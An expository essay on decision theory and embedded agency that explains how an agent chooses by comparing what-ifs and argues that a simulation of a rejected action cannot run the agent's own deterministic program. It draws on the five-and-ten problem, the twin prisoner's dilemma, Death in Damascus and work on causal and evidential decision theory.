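# How an agent chooses by comparing what-ifs, and why the simulation of a rejected action cannot contain the agent itself

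## How an agent chooses by comparing what-ifs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among the actions open to it, where an agent is anything that takes in information and puts out actions, such as a person, a chess program, or a robot. In many accounts of rational choice, the agent works out what would happen if it took each action, judges how good each result would be, and takes the action with the best result. A problem arises when the agent is a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, and is also part of the world whose future it works out. Such a program takes exactly one action on a given input, yet to reject the other actions it has to work out what would happen if it took them.

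In philosophy, a counterfactual is a statement about what would have followed from something that did not happen. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI theory that studies what an ideal reasoner inside the world would look like, speak of "action counterfactuals" when the thing that did not happen is the agent's own action. A what-if is the agent's simulation of what would happen if it took a given action.

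### The procedure

Written as a program, the method is short:

```
function AGENT(input):
    for each action a in AVAILABLE_ACTIONS(input):
        outcome[a] = SIMULATE(input, a)      # the what-if for a
        score[a]   = SCORE(outcome[a])
    return the a with the highest score[a]   # argmax
```

The operation in the last line is called argmax in mathematics. It returns the action with the highest score, not the score itself.

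Suppose a $5 note and a $10 note lie on a table. The agent may take one, and it cares only about how much money it ends up with. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their own environment, calls this the five-and-ten problem and uses it as its main illustration. The agent runs the loop once for each note and scores each what-if by the money it ends up holding, so taking the $5 note scores 5 and taking the $10 note scores 10. Argmax returns "take the $10", and the agent takes it.

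The *agent program* is the whole fixed procedure that turns the agent's input into an action, which here means everything in the box above. The *world model* is the agent's description of how the world develops, which SIMULATE uses to compute its what-ifs. The *chosen action* is the one the agent program outputs on its input, and a *rejected action* is any other available action. So if the program is deterministic, taking the $10 is already the chosen action before the loop starts, even if nobody, including the agent, has worked that out yet.

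A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every possible history. A history is the record of what the agent has observed and done so far. The two-note case has only one history, so a policy for it has a single entry. A policy is different from an agent program, since different programs can have the same policy. Here, a program with the single instruction "take the $10" has the same policy as the program that simulates both options and compares them, but only the second program computes anything about the $5.

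When the agent is unsure how the world works, the score becomes an average, and the rest of the loop stays the same. If it gives a 20% chance to the $10 note being a worthless forgery, the what-if for that note scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is still more than 5.

The loop is also neutral between the main schools of decision theory. Evidential decision theory scores an action by how good the world would probably be given the news that the agent takes it, and causal decision theory scores it by what the action would bring about. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*, treats both as decision algorithms that take an option as input and return its expected value. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give a similar loop for a rival to both theories, which goes through the actions, records the expected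 utility of each, and returns the best. So the theories disagree almost entirely about SIMULATE and SCORE, and the pseudocode doesn't specify how to write SIMULATE.

### Choice machines

The computer scientist Gary Drescher gives the most direct defence of the idea that a deterministic mechanism can choose in this way. In *Good and Real* (2006), he argues that deterministic mechanisms give rise to choice and to much else that people think is incompatible with a mechanical universe. His 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* makes the argument about choice without relying on physics. It describes a virtual world that runs as a computer program. The program specifies the initial conditions and the rule for calculating everything that follows, so everything that happens is determined. An agent in this world has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It computes that moving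 right would get it the fruit and moving left would send it over the edge. It prefers fruit to falling, so it moves right.

Drescher claims that choosing consists of this computation. In his view, an outcome that was settled from the start doesn't imply that no choice took place, just as a computer still adds a list of numbers even though the sum is already settled. He also argues that an agent that runs the comparison and gets its what-ifs right will reach its goals more often than one that acts at random, or one that does nothing in particular because the future is fixed anyway. A designer who wanted effective agents would therefore build choice machines, and natural selection could be expected to favour them too.

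The philosopher Daniel Dennett also uses the term "choice machine". According to Reason's review of his book *Freedom Evolves*, he considers people choice machines, while amoebas, birds and most other animals are "situation-action machines", with a more or less fixed stock of rules of the form "in situation A, do action B". A passage on ArtsJournal compares the situation-action machine to someone who carries a list of rules in a wallet, looks up the case at hand and does what the list prescribes without knowing why. The two kinds of machine arrive at their actions differently, but a situation-action machine with a good enough list will act just as a choice machine would. Such a list usually exists because a designer or a long run of natural selection has already sorted the actions that work from those that don't.

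The agent never goes left, toward the cliff. Drescher points out that its reasoning about going left is still useful, and that this reasoning is what ensures it doesn't go that way. He calls the relation the agent relies on "would be-if" and acknowledges that he has no theory of it. The philosopher David Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl have proposed formal accounts of counterfactuals, but Drescher doubts that either is necessarily the right one for choosing actions. I think his argument about the example answers the fatalist, at least where the what-ifs are accurate. He leaves open what makes a what-if about the cliff accurate when no fall ever happens to compare it with.

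### What "could" and "would" mean for a machine

Anna Salamon took up that gap in a series of posts in 2009, of which *Decision theory* is the third. She calls anything that runs the loop above a "could/would/should" agent. The list of available actions supplies the "could", the simulated results supply the "would", and the argmax supplies the "should". An agent can fit this definition with any list of alternatives and any payoffs. If the $5 note is labeled with a payoff of 100 and the $10 note with a payoff of 0, the program will run without error, return "take the $5", and still fit the definition. The procedure's usefulness must therefore depend on some property of the "woulds", and Salamon asks which property that is and how to compute "woulds" that have it.

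A deterministic machine goes through a single sequence of physical states, and observers describe some of them as "examining the $5 option" and a later one as "taking the $10". The everyday explanation of why comparing options works doesn't apply to such a machine, because it assumes that the agent could really take any of the options and does well by picking the best one. The machine's success therefore needs a different explanation. Humans use something like this method at least some of the time, and so do game-playing programs and scheduling software, which suggests that such an explanation exists.

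Ordinary logic cannot supply the "woulds" on its own. Salamon quotes the philosopher Nelson Goodman on a piece of butter that somebody ate yesterday and that nobody had ever heated. In elementary logic a statement "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So "if that butter had been heated to 150°F, it would have melted" comes out true, and so does "if that butter had been heated to 150°F, it would not have melted". Now put the rejected note in place of the butter. The agent does not take the $5, so "if it takes the $5, it gets $5" is true, and "if it takes the $5, it gets a million dollars" is true as well. A SIMULATE that accepted any true conditional of this sort could return any score at all for the $5. (An agent that searches for proofs of such conditionals can end up taking the $5 on the strength of one, a failure that belongs with the problems of self-knowledge.)

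Hájek makes a similar point about ethics in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. Theories that judge an act by comparing its consequences with those of the alternatives require a value for the alternatives' consequences, but he observes that, strictly speaking, an action nobody performs has no consequences. The 5 that the loop records for the $5 note therefore does not measure anything that happens in the world and must come from some other source.

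Determinism makes the problem sharper because the rejected action is inconsistent with the rest of the facts. A commenter on the transcript of Drescher's talk rightly objects to his moving from "the universe is deterministic" to "the agent's action is unalterable". Determinism rules out the combination of these laws of nature, this earlier state of the world, and a different action. It does not follow that the different action is impossible by itself, but anyone who describes a world containing it must give up something else in the combination. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow explains that standard theories of counterfactuals must deny either that the laws of nature would have held had you chosen differently, or that the universe would have begun in the same way. Both denials sound wrong, and Gallow proposes a theory meant to avoid them.

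Salamon's own proposal is to use Pearl's causal networks, in which one sets a variable to the desired value by hand and recomputes what depends on it. This gives "would" a definite meaning once someone has decided which variable to set. For an agent's choice, she finds at least three candidates, and the best action can depend on which one is set, so the question of what "would" means becomes the question of which variable to set.

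### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

Chess programs simulate thousands of moves per turn that they will never play. Programmers can build them without first settling how counterfactuals work, because the program is not part of the game it models. *Embedded Agency* explains the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which takes in a sequence of button presses and puts out a sequence of pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he looks for the button presses that lead to the best result. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy acts in the real world, which contains her, so which action she takes is one more fact about that world.

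Alexei is a *dualist agent*, an agent modelled as standing outside its world, and Emmy is an *embedded agent*, one modelled as a part of it. The difference shows up in the type of object that the agent has to reason about. For a dualist agent the two-note case is a function with one argument:

```
game(a) = the value of the note that action a takes

game(take $5)  = 5
game(take $10) = 10
```

A function has a value at every point where it is defined, even if nobody ever supplies that input. So game(take $5) equals 5 even if the agent program is deterministic and certain to output "take the $10", because the agent program does not appear in the definition of the game. The model takes the action as an input and does not describe its cause, so no fact in the model conflicts with it. The loop only has to evaluate the function at both actions and compare 5 with 10. Goodman's problem does not arise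 either, since the model contains no statement that the agent does not take the $5.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, the standard theoretical model of a very capable learner, which also chooses by comparing what-ifs. AIXI exchanges actions, observations and rewards with an environment it does not know. It assigns a probability to every computable environment and picks actions with a high expected reward. *Embedded Agency* describes AIXI as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than the environments it considers, because AIXI itself is not computable. It therefore does not have to reason about a world that contains it.

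Whether an agent is dualist depends on how it models the world and has little to do with where its hardware is. A chess computer is a physical object in a room, but its world model contains the board and pieces and leaves out the computer. This omission does no harm as long as the way the computer picks its moves affects the board only through the moves themselves.

For an embedded agent the two-note case looks different:

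```
world() = the value of the note that AGENT(two notes on the table) takes

world() = 10
```

The world is a finished program that calls the agent program at one point and produces one result. It doesn't take an action as an argument, so an expression such as world(take $5) has no meaning yet. Soares and Fallenstein similarly note that a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action, so the question of what would happen if it selected another seems ill-defined at first glance, even though the procedure faces that question. To run the loop, somebody has to turn the world program into a function of the action by deciding which part of the world to overwrite with the action under consideration and which parts to leave as they are.

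While the agent is still comparing, it does not know which note it will take, so arguably both choices are open to it and nothing it simulates contradicts any fact it has. Designers have deliberately tried to protect this ignorance. It affects whether the agent will notice a contradiction, but it does not settle what the programmer should write in SIMULATE. An agent with no idea what it is about to do still needs a model of the table, the notes and whatever is reaching for them. If that model is to match the real situation, the thing reaching is a machine that runs a particular program on a particular input, and that program takes the $10. The programmer therefore still has to decide what to put in the agent's place when simulating the $5 choice.

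## Why the simulation of a rejected action cannot run the agent itself

The programmer can put many things in the agent's place when simulating the $5 choice, but not the agent program itself. Given a $5 note and a $10 note on a table, that program takes the $10. A simulation that runs it on this input will show it taking the $10, even if the programmer has labelled the simulation "take the $5". This argument rests on four premises, none of them from physics, and giving up any one of them leads to a different way of building what-ifs.

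### The proof

Let A be the agent program, x the input it has received, and a* the action it outputs, so that A(x) = a*. Take any available action b. The what-if for b describes a world, or a small piece of one, in which b is the action taken at the moment of choice. Now suppose that the following also holds:

- *Same program.* The program that runs at the moment of choice in the what-if is A.
- *Same input.* It runs on x.
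- *Intact link.* The action taken in the what-if is whatever this run outputs.
- *Determinism.* A gives the same output every time it runs on the same input, inside a simulation as well as outside.

A *faithful copy* of the agent is A run on x inside a what-if. A *stand-in* is anything else that a what-if puts in the agent's place at the moment of choice. The proof shows that a faithful copy in control of the action forces b to be the chosen action:

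```
1. The action taken in the what-if is b.          (it is the what-if for b)
2. That action is the output of the program
   running there at the moment of choice.         (intact link)
3. That program is A.                             (same program)
4. Its input is x.                                (same input)
5. Every run of A on x outputs a*.                (determinism)
6. So the action taken in the what-if is a*.      (from 2, 3, 4 and 5)
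7. So b = a*.                                     (from 1 and 6)
```

If b is a rejected action, then b differs from a*, so line 7 is false. The what-if for b therefore breaks at least one of the four premises or contradicts itself.

The essay *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* makes a closely related argument. In its example, a robot learns its own source code and then takes action X, with the sense that it could have taken Y. Later it simulates the code on the observations it had at the time and gets X. In a world where it took Y, the same code would have to return Y on the same observations. The essay calls such a world logically incoherent, because the code and the observations determine the output.

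It is logically impossible for program A, run on input x, to output anything but a*. This is stronger than being ruled out by the laws of nature. Changing a law or an earlier event can remove the conflict between determinism and a different action, but it doesn't help here. Under other laws the machine might break down or run another program, but if it runs A on x, it outputs a*, just as 7 × 8 is 56 under any laws of physics. *Embedded Agency* concludes that designers sometimes need "counterlogicals", or logically impossible suppositions, and that this rules out most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning.

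The contradiction arises even without the whole source code. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* notes that knowing an agent maximises utility is enough to determine what it does whenever no two options tie. So the $5 what-if fails in the same way if we replace "the program is A" with "the program reliably gets the most money it can". The program that stands in for A when simulating the $5 choice must therefore do worse than A on this input, so it can't be another good maximiser with the same information and goal.

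How the failure shows up depends on how SIMULATE works. If it executes programs, it never produces a contradiction, only a mislabelled result. It runs A on the two notes, A takes the $10, and the what-if for the $5 comes back with a score of 10. So does the what-if for the $10, since both are the same simulation under different labels. Argmax then faces a tie. Suppose the agent breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, and the $5 comes first. Then A takes the $5, both what-ifs accurately show A taking the $5, both score 5, and the tie again goes to the first action. Every simulation is accurate and the agent leaves the $10 on the table. (This ignores the question of whether such simulations could ever finish.)

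A SIMULATE that reasons from a description can go wrong more subtly. The essay *a rephrasing of and footnote to an embedded agency proposal* considers a reasoner who knows that the agent uses argmax but hasn't yet worked out every score. An argmax agent takes only the best action, so the reasoner infers that if it takes X, X must have scored highest. The essay's example is a professor who wonders whether to slash his own car's tires. He is sensible, so he reasons that if he did it, he must have had an excellent reason, perhaps that the car had gone into a river and he needed the air. This makes slashing the tires seem like a good idea. In the two-note case, the same reasoning gives "if this agent takes the $5, it must have seen that the $10 is a forgery", which is consistent only because the reasoner has implicitly changed the agent's input.

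### Giving up one premise

Since the what-if can't contain the agent's own program, it contains a stand-in. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* argues that supposing f(x) = b when f(x) is really a is inconsistent, so one should look for a different function f′ with f′(x) = b and substitute it for f. The essay doesn't specify how f′ must resemble f. For the $5 choice, f′ could be a single instruction to take the $5, or A with an exception added for this one input. Both take the $5, but they may behave very differently a minute later, so somebody has to choose between them.

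The simulation can run A itself if A's input changes. Shown a $5 note and a $1 note, A takes the $5. The designer could leave the real table as it is and suppose that the agent's camera misreads the $10 note as a $1 note. This what-if runs A, keeps the link intact and returns the right score, 5. But it describes an agent with false information, which will go on believing that it took the larger note. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* proposes changing the program and the input together. If its robot had been going to take Y, the robot would have had different source code and would have seen that different code when it looked.

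Cutting the link between A's output and the action lets A run on x and output "take the $10" while the simulated hand takes the $5 anyway. This is an intervention, in which the modeller sets a variable directly and cuts its links to its causes. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) note in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that interventions can be used to formalise causal decision theory. The what-if may now contain a faithful copy of the agent, but the copy's output doesn't affect which note is taken. More precisely, then, the simulation of a rejected action can't run the agent as the source of that action.

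If we drop determinism, the agent can randomise. If A takes the $5 in one run out of a hundred, then A on x can appear in the what-ifs for both notes. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, a paper about computers that simulate the universe they belong to, uses a standard model of randomness in which a deterministic machine has an extra read-only tape of random bits. On that description, the randomising agent is a deterministic program with two inputs, A(x, r), and the what-if for the $5 runs it with a different r, so randomising amounts to changing the input. It also makes no difference to an ordinary argmax program, which ignores r and takes the $10 for every value of it.

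The rare run may also be a poor guide to the action. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that takes its best action only when cosmic rays hit it. If it takes that action, it should conclude that its hardware has malfunctioned, and it would pay a significant sum to be reset. The agent counts that expense against the action, although it is due to the cosmic rays.

### Only one what-if can contain the agent

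When b is the chosen action, line 7 of the proof is true and there is no contradiction. The what-if for the $10 can contain A running on x, with the link intact. So at most one of the n what-ifs can contain a faithful copy of A that controls the action, and the other n − 1 need something else in its place.

The agent can't make much use of this, because to put the faithful copy in the right what-if it would have to know a*, which the comparison is supposed to find. Suppose there are ten actions, the agent has scored nine of them, and the best score so far is 8. The tenth might score 9, so the agent doesn't yet know which what-if should contain the faithful copy. Once it does know, it has finished choosing and no longer needs a better simulation. The agent can sometimes learn a* before scoring every action. If it knows that no action can score above 8, it can stop at the first 8. It might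 also learn a* early by proving something about its own code, but that causes other problems. Ordinarily, a loop that treats all actions alike uses a stand-in for the agent in every what-if, including the one for the chosen action.

Treating the what-ifs alike also avoids an unfair comparison. Suppose the designer somehow knows a* and puts the real program into that what-if and a one-line stand-in into the other. Only the real program deliberates, which uses $6 worth of battery charge, and the agent cares about that charge as much as about the notes. If the real program goes into the $10 what-if, the scores are 10 − 6 = 4 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, so argmax returns "take the $5" and the program was in the wrong what-if. If it goes into the $5 what-if, the scores are 10 for the $10 and 5 − 6 = −1 for the $5, so argmax returns "take the $10" and the program was in the wrong what-if again.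 The real agent uses the $6 of charge whichever note it takes, so the $6 should be subtracted in both what-ifs or in neither.

The example is artificial, but real agents can face similar problems. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat in an environment where some actions require more computation than others. They find it unclear whether a model that treats the action as a single node and leaves out the agent's transistors can account for the risk of overheating.

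### The regress and the size of the agent

An infinite regress and a box that would have to contain itself are both real difficulties, and people often think of them when they hear that an agent can't simulate itself. The proof rests on a different difficulty.

The regress arises because A calls SIMULATE once for each of its n actions. If each simulation runs A on x, it repeats the whole comparison and calls n more, so there are n² simulations at the second level and n to the power k at depth k. With only two actions, there are over a million at depth 20. Each simulation waits for the ones below it, so none of them finishes, and the program has no chosen action because it never outputs one.

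So the regress blocks the what-if for every action, including the chosen one, whereas the proof applies only to rejected actions. The regress is also easier to avoid. A programmer can add a counter and have the program return a guess at depth k, though the simulated program then runs with a different counter value from the real one and isn't a faithful copy. Or SIMULATE can work out what A does by reasoning about its code without executing it. Neither method helps with a rejected action, because the first substitutes a different program for the agent and the second, if it reasons correctly, concludes that A chooses a*.

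The argument from size starts from the fact that an embedded agent is smaller than the world that contains it. *Embedded Agency* infers that Emmy, its example of such an agent, can't store an accurate and detailed model of her environment. Wolpert considers a stronger version, in which a computer that simulated its whole universe would have to simulate itself along with everything else, and so would seem to be more powerful than itself. Size limits the detail of every what-if, and a larger memory allows a better model. But no amount of memory would let a simulation of taking the $5 run A itself, because A doesn't output "take the $5".

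Neither problem arises if we replace the agent at the table with the one-line program "take the $10" and use an enormous computer outside the room to work out what would happen if that program took the $5. The program compares nothing, so no regress starts, and the computer has room for the table, the notes and much else. But when the computer runs the program on the two notes, the program still takes the $10. The proof applies to this program just as it does to the argmax agent. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend specifically on deliberation, or even on an agent thinking about itself, since an outside observer with unlimited resources faces it too.

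Wolpert shows that neither regress nor size rules out self-simulation in general. Suppose a universe's development is computable, and the universe contains a computer that can run any program on data about its surroundings. Then for any future moment, there is a program that makes the computer output the complete state of the universe at that moment, including the computer's own state. But the computer always finishes after the moment it simulates. If it had finished by then, its state at that moment would have to encode both itself and the state of everything else, and that code would be longer than the state it is supposed to equal. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer only counts until the moment has passed, and then works out what state the world, including the computer, was in.

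The delay matters because an agent needs its what-ifs before it acts, and a complete simulation that covers the act arrives afterwards. This applies only to complete simulations, and an agent needs far less than that to learn the value of a note. More time wouldn't remove the second limit, which is that Wolpert's computer outputs only the history that actually happens. His theorem gives no way to simulate a history in which the same program did something else.

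### A program can have its own source code

A program can contain a full description of itself, as the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, so self-reference is not the trouble. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) restates his second recursion theorem, by which, for every computable procedure f that turns any program into a program, there is some program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. A programmer may therefore write a line such as "let p be my own source code" and rely on some program existing that does this.

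The simplest case is a quine, a program that prints its own source code. It consists of a template with a gap and an instruction to fill the gap with the template and print the result. The template contains the text of the instruction, so the filled-in template is the whole program. The program avoids infinite nesting because it stores only the template and builds the full text when it runs.

Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code for at most T steps. They need the limit because a simulation without one might never return a result, and their form of the theorem requires a procedure that always does. The limit also prevents an agent from predicting its own choice this way, if simulating one step takes at least one step and the agent does some other work besides. A complete run of the agent includes simulating T steps as well as the other work,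 so it takes more than T steps, and the simulation stops before the simulated agent has chosen. Even with its complete code, the agent can use this method to simulate only the beginning of its deliberation.

The formal version of the two-note case in *Embedded Agency* uses the same technique. The agent and the universe are two short programs that refer to each other by quining. The proof still applies, even though the agent has an exact description of itself and its whole, tiny world. The exclusion follows from A(x) = a*, which is true whether or not anybody has worked it out, so it doesn't depend on the agent's access to the code. Access does let the agent find out that one of its two scenarios is inconsistent.

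### What the proof leaves open

The proof covers only what program A does on one input, x. In the what-if for the $5, a stand-in can replace A for the single choice of taking the money. The input then changes, and A can decide how to spend the $5, because no output on the new input would contradict A(x) = a*. The real agent never receives that input, since it never takes the $5, but A still has an output for it. The proof doesn't settle whether the designer should assume that A makes the later choices.

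*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* relies on the same distinction between an input and a situation. In the Transparent Newcomb puzzle, a perfect predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the money, will take that box alone and leave behind a second box containing $1,000. An agent that would take both boxes can therefore never face a full one. The predictor can still work out what the agent's program outputs when its input represents a full box, even though that situation can't occur.

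The proof also applies beyond the agent's own body. If a second machine across the room runs A on x, it too outputs a*. A what-if that changes only the output of the agent's own machine has the same program giving different outputs on the same input, and a what-if that changes neither output still has the agent choosing a*, so it doesn't simulate the rejected action.

The proof also does not rule out an agent that is unsure what it will do. It shows that A(x) has one value, but a reasoner can be uncertain what that value is. Someone who has never calculated the millionth digit of pi can reasonably give each of the ten digits a probability of one in ten. In the same way, an agent that is still deliberating can reasonably give some probability to each note.

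### The objection that a what-if need only be possible

The most natural objection to the argument rests on this uncertainty. The agent only has to consider it possible that it takes the $5, and it does so while it deliberates. *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a position of this kind and calls it counterfactual nonrealism. On this view, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, only what the agent does and its uncertainty about that beforehand. The agent asks what follows if it takes each action, and can then pick the action with the best guaranteed result.

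This successfully defends the agent's rationality. An agent that considers taking the $5 is no more confused than someone who considers both answers to an unsolved yes-or-no question in arithmetic. But the agent's ignorance doesn't determine what SIMULATE should compute. A what-if in which the action is simply set to "the agent takes the $5" contains a stand-in for the agent, even if the agent can't tell.

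Checking which outcomes are possible is also not enough to score actions. An agent that has worked out very little finds it possible that it takes the $5 and gets $5, but it may also find it possible that it takes the $5 and gets $1 million. Not knowing its own choice doesn't help the agent rule out the second outcome. For that, it needs sound beliefs about what follows from each action, and it has to use them before it learns which action it will take.

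The essay itself calls these conditionals ephemeral. With more time to think, the agent will know that it could only have taken the $10, and then every "if I take the $5" statement becomes vacuously true. An observer with more computing power may know this from the start, which makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well. The essay treats this as the main problem with the view. It also means that the objection is least useful to the agents that understand themselves best.

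## What to change in the model when supposing another action

An agent that doesn't yet know its own choice can consider every action without confusion, but its designer still has to decide what each what-if should contain. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats each what-if as an altered copy of the agent's world model. The agent builds these copies from its beliefs but doesn't believe the copies themselves, and the paper compares them to notes on scratch paper. Decision theorists disagree over what the world model should contain and how to alter it.

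In the two-note case, whatever goes along with taking the $5 note is a result of taking it, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the main theories choose alike when this holds. The theories can choose differently when something else in the world depends on the agent's program. The simplest such case adds a second machine that runs the same program.

### Two copies of one program

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein use a version in which the players are identical deterministic agents and each knows that the other is identical. The agent's own payoffs are:

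| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

The twin's payoffs mirror these. The agent cares only about its own payoff, so it has no reason to be kind to the twin.

Suppose both machines run program A on the same input x. A(x) has one value, so the machines do the same thing, and only the payoffs 2 and 1 can occur. Which one occurs depends on how the designer writes SIMULATE, the part of A that produces the scores.

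### Changing only the agent's own act

A causal decision theorist can score an act by an intervention, which cuts the arrows leading into that act in a graph of what affects what. In the twin dilemma, one arrow runs from the agent's act to its payoff and another from the twin's act to that payoff. No arrow joins the two acts, because neither machine affects the other. Setting the agent's act therefore leaves the twin's act alone. If the agent gives probability q to the twin cooperating, the scores are:

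```
cooperate:  2 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 2q
defect:     3 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 2q
```

Defecting scores 1 more for every value of q, so the agent defects. The twin does the same calculation and also defects, and each gets 1.

The stand-in here is a bare value, "cooperate" or "defect", at the point where the program's output would have reached the machine's hand. This satisfies the exclusion proof, since A's output doesn't control the act. But the twin is still connected to its program. Suppose q = 0, as the agent should believe after following the calculation above. The what-if for defecting is then accurate. In the what-if for cooperating, the twin defects because A outputs "defect", while the agent's machine, with the same program and input, cooperates. If the act is the program's output, two identical programs have different outputs for the same input. If the act is only the movement of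 a hand, the agent's machine has stopped following its program and the twin's hasn't.

Soares and Fallenstein object that the agent ends up with 1 when it could have had 2. Many decision theorists accept this result. They reply that the agent has no influence over the twin, and that defecting yields more whatever the twin does. On their view, a defector who meets another defector was unlucky rather than mistaken.

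That reply is harder to give in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from an old story. Death perfectly predicts where everyone will be tomorrow and goes there to collect them. The agent is in Damascus and can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. It values survival at $1,000,000. For $1, it can buy a truly random coin that even Death can't predict, which would give it a 50% chance of escape. A causal agent turns the coin down. It gives some probability p to Death waiting in Damascus and holds p fixed while it considers each city. Its chance of survival then seems to be 1 − p if it stays and p if it flees. The better of these is never below 50%, so the coin seems to add nothing. Yet the agent also believes that without the coin Death is certain to find it. Some causal theorists let the agent adjust p until neither city looks better, which happens at p = 50.05%, but Yudkowsky and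 Soares calculate that it still refuses the coin. This seems worse than getting 1 instead of 2, because the agent gives up what it believes is a real chance of survival.

The method also requires the designer to locate "the agent's act" in the world, which Soares and Fallenstein think becomes difficult when an agent is spread over several machines. The twin dilemma is close to this case, since both machines receive the same input x and the program can't tell from it which room it is in. A designer could describe the situation as two agents with one act each or as one agent with two acts. If the designer sets both acts at once, cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1.

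### Keeping the laws and the past

Even without a twin, determinism makes it unclear how an intervention can leave the rest of the world alone. Gallow states the puzzle as four claims about someone who in fact chose option a:

- *Laws.* Had they not chosen a, no law of nature would have been broken.
- *Beginning.* Had they not chosen a, the universe would have begun in the same way.
- *Difference.* Had they not chosen a, something that is actually true would have been false.
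- *Closure.* If two things would have been so, then whatever they jointly necessitate would have been so too.

Each claim is plausible, but they can't all be true. Under determinism, the laws and the beginning together necessitate every truth. If both would have been the same had the person chosen differently, then by Closure every actual truth would still have been true, including that the person chose a. This contradicts Difference. David Lewis gave up Laws, so on his account a small miracle precedes the different choice. Cian Dorr gives up Beginning, so on his account the whole of history would have been slightly different.

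Either answer causes problems for causal decision theory, as Gallow explains with bets adapted from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Suppose you are certain that the laws are deterministic and never broken. Bet a pays $10 if no law is ever broken and nothing otherwise. Bet b pays $1 if no law is ever broken and $11 otherwise. Bet a is obviously better. But on Lewis's account, if you take a, then taking b would have involved a miracle and paid $11. If you take b, then taking a would have involved a miracle and paid nothing. In both cases b looks better by $1, so causal decision theory recommends b. A bet on how the universe began raises the same problem for Dorr's account.

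Gallow keeps Laws and Beginning and gives up Closure. One causal model contains the choice of bet, whether a law is broken, and the winnings. The choice has no influence on the laws, so setting it to b leaves the laws unbroken, and b pays $1. A second model does the same for the beginning of the universe, which also stays unchanged when the choice is set to b. Gallow requires every combination of values of a model's variables to be possible. The actual laws and beginning together leave only one possible choice, so no correct model can contain all three.

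This avoids the bad advice, but the theory doesn't settle what b would have paid if the bets are on the joint claim that no law is ever broken and the universe began as it did. Gallow doesn't count this against causal decision theory, because a person might control a joint claim without controlling either half. For example, suppose someone could have flipped a coin but didn't. They couldn't have made it land heads or made it land tails, but they did control whether the joint claim "it lands neither heads nor tails" was true.

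The same requirement seems to matter for the twins. A model can contain both the agent's act and the twin's act, because machines can malfunction and so every combination of acts is possible. It can't also contain a variable for whether both machines correctly run A on x, because if they do and the twin defects, the agent must defect too. On this test, the designer has to leave that variable out to intervene on the agent's act alone, even though it represents what makes the other machine a twin.

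### An act without a cause

Schwarz asks in *The Mystery of Agency* how we can evaluate an act as if nothing had caused it, when we know that choices have causes. Jack can get to town by bus for £2 or by hired limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich. But nobody would advise him to hire it because he'd then be rich, or warn him against it because he'd then have a brain tumour. When we evaluate a choice, we consider its results and ignore what might have led to it.

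Determinism makes this harder to justify. Suppose someone asks Jocasta whether certain deterministic laws hold. She believes they do and wants only to tell the truth, so she should say "yes". But on Lewis's account, if she had said "no", a law would have been broken and "no" would also have been true, so "yes" has no advantage.

Schwarz approaches the problem by designing a robot. Its options are better listed as primitive *motor commands*, X1, X2 and so on, than as movements such as raising its left arm, because the electrical signal that usually raises the arm will press it against a wall if one is in the way. Choosing X2 sends a current down a red wire. The robot's database lists what tends to follow X2, for example that the arm goes up unless something blocks it, but not what leads to X2. The robot therefore can't choose X2 because of what that choice would indicate about the past.

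Inside the what-if, a symbol that describes no real event replaces the agent. It can't contradict A(x) = a* because it doesn't refer to A. In reality, the robot's processor produced the command through ordinary causes, and Schwarz concludes that the uncaused act is a useful fiction. He suspects that the only accurate alternative would be to model the agent as a physical system, which would be far less tractable.

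In everyday cases this is a good explanation of why interventions work. It doesn't settle the twin dilemma, because the designer still has to decide whether to list the twin's cooperation among the things that follow the command to cooperate. Schwarz suggests letting the robot learn the list by trial and error, but the result would depend on how the robot experiments. If each machine tries commands at random using its own source of randomness, the robot will find no connection between its act and the twin's. If both use the same sequence of pseudorandom numbers, the robot will find that the twin cooperates exactly when the robot does.

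### Conditioning on the act

Evidential decision theory leaves every arrow in the model intact. To score an action, the agent considers only the possibilities in which it takes that action and averages their values, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. The twin always does what the agent does, so the agent gets 2 whenever it cooperates and 1 whenever it defects, and it therefore cooperates.

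What occupies the agent's place is the agent as its own beliefs describe it, running A on x and producing the act in question. Since A(x) has only one value, one of the two what-ifs describes something mathematically impossible. The agent doesn't notice because it doesn't know which. (If it were certain of its choice, the rejected act would have probability zero and its score would be undefined, which is a problem of self-knowledge.)

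The standard objection to conditioning is that it keeps connections it should ignore. The smoking lesion problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent the cancer.

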